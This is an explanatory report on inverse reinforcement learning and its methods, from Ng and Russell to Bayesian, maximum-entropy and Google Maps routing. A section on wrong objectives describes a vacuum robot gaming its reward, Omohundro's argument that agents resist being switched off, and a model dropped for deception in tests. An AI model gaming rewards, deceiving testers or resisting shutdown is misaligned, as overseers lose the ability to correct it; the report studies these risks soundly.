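# Inverse reinforcement learning, and whether learning human preferences makes AI less like a strictly rational optimiser

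## Rational agents, human choosers and the idea of learning what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for working out what someone wants by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical measure of success, and the machine searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well on it. IRL instead infers the measure of success from observed behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. He and others later took it up as a way to give AI systems human preferences instead of objectives hand-written by engineers.

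Some people expect that a machine with preferences learned from people would, as a side benefit, behave more like a person and less like the perfectly rational agent of decision theory. Judging that idea requires some understanding of the rational agent and of how people fall short of it.

### A rational agent and an umbrella

A commuter is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a grey morning. Her *state* is the situation she is in, which here means being at home under a grey sky with her umbrella on its hook. Her *actions* are taking the umbrella or leaving it. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action she takes in each state, or the probability that she takes each action. "Take it when the sky is grey, leave it when the sky is blue" is a policy, and so is "when the sky is grey, take it four days in five".

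A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for her. Suppose she loses 1 point for carrying the umbrella out of the house and 10 for getting soaked on the walk home, and nothing else matters. On grey days it rains 30% of the time. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on.

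The nuisance of carrying the umbrella comes now and the rain comes one step later, so taking it is worth −1 and leaving it is worth γ × 0.3 × (−10), or −3γ. With γ at 0.9, leaving it is worth −2.7, so she takes it. With γ at 0.3, leaving it is worth −0.9, so she leaves it, although she dislikes getting soaked as much as before. A neighbour who sees her walk out without it cannot tell whether she doesn't mind rain or gives little weight to the future.

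An agent that always does this sum, and always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, is an *expected utility maximiser*. Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a reward belongs to a single step, while the utility of a state includes all the rewards the agent can expect from then on. The reward function for backgammon is short, with a reward of zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192. The utility of a mid-game position is enormously complicated, because it averages over every roll of the dice still to come. A large part of the appeal of IRL is that finding a compact reward function behind complicated behaviour would explain a great deal at once.

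### What "rational" means

The usual justification for representing a person's wishes as numbers is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They started only with preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and imposed four conditions on those preferences.

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
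- *Transitivity*: an agent who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
- *Continuity*: if tea is better than coffee and coffee better than water, then some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good as coffee for certain.
- *Independence*: mixing the same extra possibility into two lotteries does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

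An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Each outcome in between gets its value from the gamble between best and worst that the agent finds equally good. If the agent finds coffee as good as a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, coffee has a utility of 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's.

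Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed only that the agent's choices fit the pattern of someone who calculates, not that she calculates anything herself. They put no limits on what she may care about, so both a miser and a saint can satisfy the axioms. The axioms allow caution too. A person whose whole savings are $1,000 may refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000 without breaking any axiom, even though the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. Rationality in this sense is *coherence*, the consistency of choices with the axioms. It does not imply coldness or selfishness, though the everyday phrase "strictly rational" tends to suggest them.

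According to Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. It can still be used to prescribe choices even though people do not choose this way, but it is harder to defend as a way to explain or predict them.

### How people depart from it

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of problems that illustrate the trouble with very little arithmetic. One group of people imagined receiving $1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between a sure gain and a gamble. Another group imagined receiving $2,000, then chose between a sure loss and a gamble. These figures follow the dollar version reprinted in Financial Advisor, a trade magazine.

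| Gift | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Gain $500 (ends with $1,500) | Even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing (ends with $2,000 or $1,000) | 84% |
| $2,000 | Lose $500 (ends with $1,500) | Even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing (ends with $1,000 or $2,000) | 31% |

In money terms, both rows offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. An expected utility maximiser who judges the options by how much money she ends up with may pick either, but she has to pick the same one both times. Most of the first group chose as if the utility of $1,500 were higher than the average of the utilities of $1,000 and $2,000, while most of the second group chose as if it were lower.

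Each group saw only one version, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves outright. But if the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people (84 minus 31) would change their answer with the wording. A defender of the theory can reply that losing $500 is a different outcome from gaining $500, even when the final sum is equal, and the axioms do leave open what counts as an outcome. This reply works, but a utility function that may depend on how the question is phrased can accommodate almost any choice, so it predicts very little.

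### Why a wrong objective is dangerous

Artificial intelligence adopted the ideal of rational choice rather than a model of how people actually choose. In Russell's account, the field tried several definitions of intelligence in its early years, including imitation of human behaviour, and then settled on the rational agent, which perceives and acts to achieve its objectives as fully as it can. Someone else specifies the objectives, and the theory covers only how to achieve them.

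Objectives are hard to write down, even for small tasks. A reward function may fail to capture what the designer wanted, and Stanford University's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* list this among the main drawbacks of reinforcement learning. In the standard toy example, from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, for ever. Russell calls the general difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his food and family to gold. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that the makers of any machine that people cannot easily interrupt need to be "quite sure" that the goal they build into it matches what they really want.

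A wrong objective is more dangerous in a powerful optimiser than in a weak one, for two reasons. A powerful optimiser finds ways of scoring well that its designers never thought of, and it has a reason to resist correction. The second point goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running, even if it has no survival instinct. Russell's example is a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch it if it has been switched off.

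Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned such arguments into general theses. As Sandberg (2024) summarises them in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, high intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, or even moral behaviour, and dangerous behaviour is a common outcome unless designers take steps to avoid it. Reviewing the case in 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could have general intelligence without the common sense and social judgement that would temper its pursuit of a goal. If she is right, the machine in the Midas story would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous. The disagreement is about whether competence brings human values with it, and the vacuum robot example cannot settle this because the robot has almost no competence.

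The worry began with hand-written reward functions but has continued beyond them. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the same story to a user's badly thought-out prompt to an advanced system.

### Learning the objective instead

Russell was originally interested in IRL for both scientific and practical reasons. Scientists who want to understand animals and people cannot observe their reward functions, so they have to infer them. Slides from a 2024 McGill University course give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The practical use was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, covers both uses and defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Optimality is a strong assumption to make about people, as the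 gambles above suggest.

The usual reason for recovering the reward function instead of copying the behaviour is that a reward function is shorter and transfers better to new situations. Suppose the commuter moves to a town where grey skies bring rain only 5% of the time. Her old policy of taking the umbrella whenever the sky is grey is now a mistake, but her reward function still holds, and applying it to the new town gives the right choice, which is to leave the umbrella at home.

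The step from there to AI safety looks short: let the machine watch people, infer their reward function, and act on it. Russell points out that this goes wrong almost at once. A robot that watches its owner in the morning learns that coffee is desirable, and nobody wants a robot that pursues coffee for itself. What the owner needs is a robot whose aim is that *she* should get what she wants. Russell therefore set out three principles, which in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* come to this:

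1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell means these principles as guidance for developers, not as code. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" covers any choice between options. IRL is a possible way to implement the last principle. The machine's uncertainty about preferences has a separate role, and Russell now emphasises it more than the slogan "teach machines our values" would suggest. He discussed this in an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI had scrapped a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, that had proved deceptive in tests. According to a Ukrainian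 summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regrets having used the term "alignment" because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

### Berkeley and Oxford

Most of the work in this tradition comes from two universities. At Berkeley, Russell and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) in 2016, with a grant of about $5.6 million over five years from Good Ventures. Its faculty include the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, and its researchers extended IRL, in which a machine watches a person, to settings where the two work together.

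Oxford's work on IRL began at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 as a multidisciplinary group within the university's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg recounts that its researchers tried several approaches to safe AI, including learning human values through IRL, isolating a system from the world and making it safe to interrupt. Owain Evans led the project most relevant to this report. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the project started from the problem that existing algorithms assumed people plan and act optimally, whereas people procrastinate, act on impulse and plan worse routes than Google Maps does. Evans and his collaborators wanted algorithms that could learn what such people prefer. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In Oxford's computer science department,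 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied the mathematical limits of inferring preferences from behaviour.

### The claim, and three things to learn from a person

This report examines the claim that a machine which learns its preferences from people will choose roughly as people do, and so will be less like an expected utility maximiser than a machine with a hand-written objective. Many who find this plausible also find it reassuring, because the Midas problem concerns relentless optimisers.

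"Learning from people", though, can mean learning their values, their choice rule or their policy. The commuter's *values* are the numbers in her reward function, 1 point for the nuisance and 10 for the soaking. Her *choice rule* is how she gets from those numbers to an action. Suppose she weighs the chances sensibly but is often in a hurry, and forgets the umbrella one grey morning in five. Her *policy* is the resulting behaviour, which is to take an umbrella on four grey mornings out of five.

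A machine that copies her policy will forget the umbrella too, but one that learns her values and optimises for them will hand her the umbrella every grey morning, which is probably what she would like, though it isn't how she behaves. A machine that also learns her choice rule can predict that she will forget, but its designers still have to decide whether it should follow that rule itself or only allow for it in her. Standard IRL assumes a choice rule and estimates a person's values from their behaviour.

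## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

The simplest choice rule a learner can assume is that the person never makes a mistake. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* makes this assumption, and most later methods relax it. All of these methods need four inputs: the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a record of what someone did. Everything except the record makes up a *Markov decision process* with its reward function missing.

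### Ng and Russell's condition

A man lives in a flat with two rooms, a kitchen and a study. At each step he can stay or cross to the other room. He always crosses from the study to the kitchen and never leaves the kitchen.

Ng and Russell write his rewards as a list R with one number per state, which here means one per room. A table P₁ holds, for each room, the chances of where he will be next if he acts as he usually does. Another table, Pₐ, holds the same chances for some other action a. His behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every alternative a,

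(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals the infinite sum R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + ⋯, where I is the identity matrix. This is the total discounted reward he can expect starting from each room if he keeps acting as he does. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference between the reward he can expect after his own action and after the alternative. If no entry in the result is negative, he never has a reason to deviate.

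For the flat, the formula only requires the kitchen's reward to be at least as large as the study's. Rewards of 10 and 0 meet this requirement, but so do 0.001 and 0, −5 and −6, and 0 and 0. An all-zero reward function fits any person's behaviour in any environment, because the formula multiplies everything by R, so every action is equally good when R is zero.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the solutions. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they looked for the reward function that makes the observed action better than the next-best one by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards and a penalty that grows with their size. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program for the flat maximises 2(k − s) − λ(|k| + |s|), where k and s are the rewards for the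 kitchen and the study and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. If λ is below 2, the answer is 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the study, and if λ is above 2, both rewards are 0. The man behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the researcher's choice of λ.

The method also requires the expert's entire policy, but an observer typically sees only traces of the expert's behaviour, as Martin notes in a set of lecture slides. Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from such traces. It finds a reward function under which the expert outperforms every policy tried so far, computes the best policy for that reward function, adds that policy to the set for comparison, and repeats.

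### Matching feature counts

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) turned that loop into a method with a guarantee. They wrote that, for example, they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". So they assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of *features* of a state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the right-hand lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

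For any policy, one can add up how much of each feature it produces over time, discounting later steps. Abbeel and Ng call these totals *feature expectations*. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations. Two policies with equal feature expectations are therefore equally good whatever the weights are, and a learner that matches the expert's totals will match the expert's performance without knowing what the expert values. The algorithm runs as follows:

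1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, a random mixture of the collected policies performs within ε of the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which matters when there are millions of states. But Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never find the expert's true weights.

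The researchers tested the algorithm in a motorway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm reproduced all five. For a "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, it gave collisions a weight of 0.234, compared with −0.077 for a "nice" style. A style that kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars also caused crashes, but its collision weight was close to zero, at 0.009. In this case, the weights distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who didn't care, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

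### Boltzmann rationality

Real demonstrators are less consistent than these methods would like. The usual remedy is a choice model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person facing a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(βU(c)) / Σ exp(βU(c′))

Here U(c) is the utility of option c, the sum runs over all the options c′, and β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better ones. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach those of an expected utility maximiser. Larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. At β = 1, she picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if its utility is lower by 1, but only 5% of the time if it is lower by 3.

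The formula has several justifications, which differ on whether the person is making mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the economists' version to work by Daniel McFadden in the 1970s. In this version, the person always picks the best option, but her utilities include things an observer cannot see, such as a sore shoulder that makes an umbrella a burden today. If those hidden parts follow a particular probability distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the observer sees exactly the pattern of choices the formula predicts. Another derivation supposes that finding out how good her options are takes time or effort, and that she gathers information optimally. Machine learning researchers often just give the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about that.

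On the economists' reading, a "noisy" chooser is perfectly rational but has reasons the observer cannot see, so a good fit between the formula and someone's behaviour does not show that she is irrational.

The formula also has a well-known flaw. It makes the odds between two options depend only on the utilities of those two, a property economists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to take her black umbrella or to leave without one. She then buys a second, identical umbrella. The formula now gives each of the three options one chance in three, so her chance of carrying an umbrella rises from a half to two thirds, although the second umbrella should make no difference to her. If a machine used the formula to infer her preferences and saw her still carrying an umbrella half the time, it would wrongly infer that she had come to like each umbrella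 less.

### A Bayesian update by hand

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this choice model to give every candidate reward function a probability instead of searching for the single best one. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate. It multiplies each prior by the probability that a person with those rewards would have acted as observed, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here, the utility of an action is the total reward the person can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards.

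Suppose a machine watches the commuter on three grey mornings. It has all the earlier figures (a 1-point penalty for carrying the umbrella, a 30% chance of rain, γ at 0.9) except her penalty for getting soaked, which it treats as equally likely to be 10 points or 1. She takes the umbrella twice and leaves it once.

| | Soaking costs 10 | Soaking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
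| Value of leaving it | −2.7 | −0.27 |
| Chance that she takes it (β = 1) | 0.846 | 0.325 |
| Chance that she leaves it (β = 1) | 0.154 | 0.675 |
| Chance of take, take, leave (β = 1) | 0.110 | 0.071 |
| Posterior probability (β = 1) | 61% | 39% |
| Posterior probability (β = 3) | 40% | 60% |

With β at 1, the machine assigns somewhat more probability to the hypothesis that she hates getting wet. With β at 3, the same three mornings make it more probable that she minds only a little. If the penalty for a soaking is 10 points, she made one mistake and lost 1.7 points. If the penalty is 1 point, she made two mistakes but lost only 0.73 points on each, or 1.46 in all. A higher β, which means assuming that she chooses more reliably, shifts probability towards the hypothesis with the smaller total loss.

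Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the learner loses least on average if it behaves optimally for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The average penalty for a soaking is 6.5 points when β is 1 and 4.6 when β is 3. Carrying the umbrella is worthwhile whenever the penalty is more than 3.7, so the machine hands it to her in both cases, even when it assigns a probability above one half to her not minding the rain. The machine's own policy maximises expected utility, even though it models her choices as noisy.

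With more than a handful of states, there are too many candidate reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, spends more time where the posterior probability is high, and averages the functions it visits. Each step requires the optimal policy for a new reward function, which takes a lot of computation to find from scratch. Because a small step usually changes the policy only slightly, the algorithm adjusts the previous policy instead. The tests used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and deliberately imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning a little early, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method.

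Ng and Russell's method is a special case of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It returns the most probable reward function when the expert is perfect, the whole policy is known and the prior favours rewards near zero. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted most of the other early algorithms into the same framework. More recent work has tried to reduce the computation the search requires. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which searches over the values of actions and calculates the rewards from them.

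### Maximum entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addressed a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method. When the demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match her feature totals, and the method gives no reason to prefer any of them. The paper applied the exponential formula to whole paths instead of single actions. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the path's feature totals and θ (theta) the reward weights. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's feature totals, the exponential one has the highest *entropy*, which means that it spreads probability across paths as evenly as the match allows.

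The algorithm fits each weight by comparing predicted and observed totals. If drivers covered more miles of motorway than the current weights predict, it raises the weight on motorways, and if they covered fewer, it lowers that weight. It stops when the totals agree. Predicting the totals takes most of the computation. The algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the origin to find how often a driver would pass along each road.

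Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On 53% of the test trips, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's route. The fastest route met this threshold on 43% of trips, and a model that applies Boltzmann choice separately at each junction, as Bayesian IRL does, met it on 50%.

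The two kinds of Boltzmann model differ when, for example, three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and it gives different figures for the journey back. The path model gives each route a third in both directions. Ziebart and colleagues count this in favour of the path model, and they seem right when the routes are truly distinct. But if the two routes that share a turn are nearly the same road, the path model has the duplicate umbrella problem.

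### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

The Boltzmann formula can also be applied to options other than actions or routes. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argued that nearly everything a person does to guide a machine is a choice from a set of options, even if nobody states what the options are. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a vase has chosen that push over every other possible push, and over not pushing at all. To learn from it, the machine needs to know her options and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour, and it can then use the formula to calculate their probabilities.

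| What the person does | What she chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | That way of doing it |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push, including none | The movement the robot would make after that push |
| Compares two behaviours | The two behaviours | The behaviour itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping now or carrying on as planned |

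One advantage is that a machine can combine different kinds of evidence. If it has seen two demonstrations, a push and a comparison, it can multiply the four probabilities, as with the three grey mornings. A demonstration reveals more than a comparison, because it sets one behaviour above a vast number of others instead of just one. But people can compare behaviours they could never demonstrate, such as backflips, and developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons.

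The weak point is that the machine usually has to guess which options the person had. If the woman by the vase could reach only the robot's wrist, the fact that she didn't push its elbow is not evidence of her preferences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan noted that a machine could also learn from a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give.

### Inferring a reward function or copying a policy

*Imitation learning* copies the person's policy directly, without inferring a reward function. It doesn't need a theory of how she chooses, or even the assumption that she has a goal. Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning produce different behaviour when the person makes mistakes or the environment changes.

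Suppose that on 100 grey mornings the commuter takes her umbrella 80 times and forgets it 20 times. An imitator will do the same. A learner that assumes she never errs can only conclude that she is exactly indifferent between taking it and leaving it, which implies a penalty of 3.7 points for getting soaked. A Boltzmann learner concludes that she prefers to take the umbrella and sometimes makes a mistake. It estimates the penalty at 8.8 points if it assumes β = 1 and 5.4 if it assumes β = 3. The true penalty is 10 points, but either estimate is good enough here, because with either one the machine would take the umbrella every time.

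She then moves to a town where it rains on 15% of grey days. The imitator still takes the umbrella 80% of the time, because it never learned what the umbrella is for. Here an umbrella is worth carrying only if the penalty for a soaking is more than 7.4 points. The learner that assumed a β of 1 correctly keeps taking it, but the one that assumed a β of 3 leaves it at home, and she gets wet. The two learners behaved identically in the old town, so testing them there would not have revealed the difference.

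Rawat and Rust describe an extreme version of this, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits any behaviour perfectly, but it only restates the policy, so a Boltzmann chooser with this reward function would behave in every new environment just as she did in the old one. The usual argument for IRL, that rewards transfer to new situations and policies don't, therefore holds only if something rules out reward functions of this kind. The methods above rely on a short list of features or a preference for small rewards to rule them out.

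Mistakes also cause problems when they are common. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that methods of this type tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, whether or not it benefits them. If the commuter had forgotten her umbrella on 60 mornings out of 100, the Boltzmann learner would have inferred that she prefers to risk the rain. Handling mistakes that follow a pattern requires a different choice model.

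Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL algorithm with baselines on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. One baseline copied the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and moved at random elsewhere. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while this baseline needed far more. However, the conditions suited IRL, because the expert was optimal and the true reward function was a weighted sum of the features that the algorithm had.

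### Route recommendation in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model of the world's roads with 200 million states. Its developers trained it on 110 million trips, and the final reward function has 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to individual stretches of road. They compared the model with a system that picks the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

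They measured success by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving, the match rate rose from about 43% to 50% of trips worldwide, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%, though the published figures cover only nine test cities, where the match rate rose from about 45% to 56%. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and some of them were presumably following the old system's advice, which would make that system look better than it was.

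*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains why Google learned rewards rather than a policy. Each destination creates a slightly different decision problem. The same road rewards work for all of them, whereas a policy would need separate instructions for each destination. Google can compute the reward of every road once, store the results and run an ordinary route search for each request.

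That search always returns the route with the highest reward, so the system fits a noisy model to drivers' choices but does not choose routes the way drivers do. If it did, it would send some users down worse roads, in proportion to how often other people take them.

The team's algorithm assumes noisy choice for the next H steps and perfect planning beyond that. Setting H to 1 gives the Bayesian choice model, and setting it to infinity gives the maximum entropy one. The algorithm did best with H set to 10, and the team suggests that people may plan this way, carefully for the near future and roughly for the rest. The evidence for that is thin, because the algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4% for driving. Using a richer reward function helped much more. In the nine test cities, the same algorithm matched 45.5% of drives with a simple linear reward function and 50.3% with the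 largest one.

One of the learned rewards is for a road in Nottingham. Google's data marked the road as private because it has a gate, so the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. In practice the gate is almost never closed, and people drove straight through. The algorithm gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This improved the recommendations, but it doesn't mean that drivers like the gate. The data about the road was wrong, and the algorithm could account for the drivers' choices only by changing its estimate of their preferences.

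### The methods in 2026

Economists have been solving much the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, and Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey shows that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same equations. Economists mostly want to predict what people will do under policies that no government has tried. One team estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under Denmark's very high tax on new cars, then calculated that cutting that tax and raising the one on petrol would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only imitated behaviour could not have produced this forecast, because there was almost no behaviour under a lower tax to learn from.

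In recent work on imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues drop the Boltzmann formula and return to inequalities like Ng and Russell's. Someone sets an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators are varied enough, the set converges to reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody ever demonstrated that policy. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy methods stay wrong by a fixed amount.

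The inferred range then depends on the limit declared for the commuter's average loss from mistakes. She forgets her umbrella on one grey morning in five and loses 1.7 points each time, an average of 0.34 points per grey morning. If the declared limit is 0.34, the learner infers that a soaking loses her between 2.1 and 10 points, which just includes the true value of 10. If someone assumes she does better and declares 0.2, the range narrows to between 2.8 and 7.4 points and excludes the true value.

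## Modelling people who are mistaken, inconsistent or short-sighted

A limit on how much people lose through mistakes does not specify what kind of mistakes they make. The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random slips, which average out. If the commuter forgets her umbrella one grey morning in five, a learner that watches her for a year can estimate that rate and allow for it.

Now suppose that she never forgets anything, but wrongly believes that it rains on 5% of grey days instead of 30%. She therefore values leaving the umbrella at −0.45 and taking it at −1, so she leaves it every time. A learner that assumes she knows the true chance of rain infers that she loses less than 3.7 points by getting soaked, although the true loss is still 10. Observing her for another year would only make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate, because she makes the same mistake every morning.

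Many human errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that accounts for this error, known as the planning fallacy, can infer that the student wanted to finish sooner, but one that allows only for random error can't rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

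The remedy is to include the person's errors in the choice model. The Bayesian calculation stays the same, except that each candidate explanation now combines a reward function with a description of those errors.

### Preferences that reverse

A constant discount factor γ reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each extra step of waiting, but people are often more impatient about short delays than about long ones. *Hyperbolic discounting*, a common model of this, multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means the person is more impatient.

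Suppose k is 1 and the commuter is thinking about dinner. A doughnut worth 6 to her is two steps away, and a meal worth 10 to her at a vegetarian café is three steps away. The route to the café passes the doughnut shop.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0 | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |
| At the doughnut shop, two steps later | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |

So she books a table at the café, sets out, and eats a doughnut on the way. With a constant γ, she wouldn't do this, because her preference would be the same at home and at the shop. She would prefer the café if γ were above 0.6 and the doughnut if it were below. Evans and colleagues' conference slides give a version with money, in which someone prefers $80 in eight days to $70 in seven, but a week later takes the $70.

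Suppose that her choices at the shop follow the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. The doughnut is ahead by 1 point there, so she eats it on 73% of evenings. A learner that assumes she is rational is given the doughnut's value of 6 and assumes that γ is 0.9. To fit the 73%, 0.9 times the value of the café meal must equal 5, so the learner estimates that the meal is worth about 5.6. It infers that she likes doughnuts better, and if it could have either one delivered to her home at once, it would order doughnuts.

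Changing γ does not help. With γ at 0.5, the learner correctly infers from her behaviour at the shop that the meal is worth 10, but it then predicts that she will also prefer the doughnut when she is at home, by 1.5 to 1.25, which contradicts her repeated table bookings. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting with k at 1 infers that half the meal's value is 5, so the meal is worth 10, and it also accounts for the bookings.

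This treats the undiscounted numbers as what she really wants and the discounting as a bias, as Evans and colleagues do. It fits the smoker who wants to quit, but the observer has to judge, before the inference starts, which of her preferences count, those she has at home or those she has at the shop door.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person who plans several steps ahead has to predict her own later choices, and a hyperbolic discounter can do this well or badly. A *naive* planner assumes that her later self will rank the options as she ranks them now, so at home she expects to walk past the doughnut shop. A *sophisticated* planner knows that she would give in, and may take another route. With the numbers above, a detour that adds one step makes the café meal worth 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0 from home, the same as the doughnut she would otherwise eat. One step is therefore the longest detour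 she would accept.

Evans and colleagues built both planners into a choice model and tried it on a small grid map with two branches of a doughnut chain, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the doughnut shop near it instead. A well-informed rational agent would not do this, whatever her tastes, because the other doughnut shop is closer to where she started. In another, Beth takes a longer route to avoid the tempting doughnut shop, and eats at the café.

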